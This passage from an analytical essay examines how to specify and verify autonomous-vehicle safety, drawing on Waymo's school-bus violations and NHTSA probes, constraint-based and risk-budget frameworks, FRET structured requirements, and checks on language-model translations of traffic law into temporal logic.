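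An accuracy target is a poor substitute for the missing specification. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that meant 3,000, the 12 citations over about seven weeks amount to one per 1,750 encounters. At that rate, the cars would have met a requirement to be right 99.9% of the time. The real violation rate was probably higher, since citations count only the violations that somebody caught. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it thought other, earlier incidents were likely because the fleet drove about two million miles a week.

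The fix did not end the violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 to find out whether the recall had been adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The January case suggests one reason, since the fix was for cars that had determined they were in the way and could not help a car that had received a wrong answer.

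Waymo replies in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has received no citations since March 2026. Part of that period was the summer holiday, but at the previous autumn's rate, even 20 weeks of term would have brought more than 30 citations. The absence of citations is therefore good evidence of improvement if the cars still meet as many school buses with cameras.

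### Safety as a list of constraints

The school district and Waymo also disagreed about what the violations meant. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports the district police chief's account that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo pointed out that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. Both sides could be right about their facts, since cars with a low average crash rate can still habitually pass stopped school buses. Parents would not accept the low crash rate as an excuse for those violations.

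Koopman and Widen's proposed definitions would settle this in the district's favour. A system would be acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on another aspect of the system. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance would each be one possible constraint among several. The definitions also broaden "risk" to cover patterns of losses, weighted by how much the consequences matter to the people affected.

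Koopman and Widen base their argument on incidents that a crash rate describes badly or not at all. Robotaxis drove into emergency scenes, dragging barrier tape and downed power lines, and one got stuck in wet concrete in a construction zone. Another entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren on. Modelling an entire city's emergency services is impractical for a car maker, so Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules of behaviour, such as leaving the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with lights and sirens on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software estimates.

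This is useful to an engineer, who can test for a rule like that. But if "all" is taken literally, nobody could ever show that a car was acceptable, because some requirements are still unknown, such as those that future court decisions will create. Koopman and Widen acknowledge this, and also that designers cannot reasonably deal with every such risk before release. Stakeholders may also want incompatible things, and the definition provides no way to choose between them. For example, a school district may want no robotaxis on the road at eight in the morning, when a blind commuter depends on one to get to work.

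Koopman and Widen's partial answer is to continue safety engineering for as long as the vehicle is in service and add constraints as people discover them. That works if "all constraints" means those on a dated list, and if someone other than the manufacturer can add to it. The list should also include a limit on total harm, so that people can at least detect an unlisted hazard, though only after it has hurt enough people to exceed the limit.

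### Explicit risk, structured English and automatic translation

In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) propose deriving behaviour from a stated level of risk. They object that ISO 26262 does not state its criteria for acceptable risk, or how much each safety measure must reduce the risk. Its integrity levels combine how much a measure would reduce risk if it worked with how reliably it works. IEC 61508, an older industrial standard, treats these separately, and in the proposed framework developers do the same.

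The pedestrian example shows why this is worth doing. If the car never yielded, it would hit a pedestrian once in 100 hours (two encounters an hour, one in 200 of them ending in a collision). The budget is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so yielding has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000. Suppose that 1% of the people who cross run out from more than a metre behind the kerb, where the definition of "about to cross" doesn't apply. If no other rule protects them, even flawless software would reduce the risk only by a factor of 100, so making the software more reliable could not meet the budget.

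Salem and colleagues leave it to society to set the framework's acceptable level of risk, and they leave validation in open traffic to later work. They also repeat Goodall's argument that a risk-based approach always recommends some action, whereas a set of rules may only reveal a conflict. That is an advantage in an emergency, but the quality of the recommendation depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used.

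Structured requirement languages address a smaller problem, ambiguous sentences. In FRET, a tool developed at NASA, engineers write each requirement in restricted English, with separate fields for the condition, component, timing and response, and the tool translates it into a temporal-logic formula. An engineer who has to fill in a timing field is less likely to leave the timing out. Benjumea and colleagues used similar structured English for the stopping rule of their nuclear inspection robot. The pedestrian rule might become "whenever a person is about to cross and the distance is at least 21.7 metres, the ADS shall, until the person is clear, stay outside the crossing". But the formula treats "about to cross" as a variable that is either true or false, and FRET cannot check whether engineers have defined it well.

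Large language models can draft the formulas from ordinary legal text, which would save much of the labour of encoding a traffic code, but their mistakes are often hard to see. Software can easily reject a malformed formula. The faulty red-light rule discussed earlier was well formed, but it wrongly classed cars that had entered the junction on green as violations. Running it on recordings of lawful driving would expose the fault. If a model translated 95% of rules correctly, a code of 200 rules would contain ten wrong formulas, and nothing would distinguish them from the correct ones. A high benchmark score also means only that the model's formulas match those of the experts who wrote the reference answers, and experts can read a law differently.

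Another check is to have two models translate each rule and use a solver to search for a situation where the two formulas give different verdicts. For the pedestrian rule, one model might use an ordinary "until", which requires the person to clear the crossing eventually, and the other "weak until", which does not. The solver would return the case of someone who stands at the kerb forever, and a lawyer could say which verdict is right without reading any logic. If each model is 95% accurate and their errors are independent, about 20 of the 200 rules would need this review. But models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss. It would also miss the error if both formulas used the one-metre definition of "about to cross", which leaves out a child running between two queuing cars.
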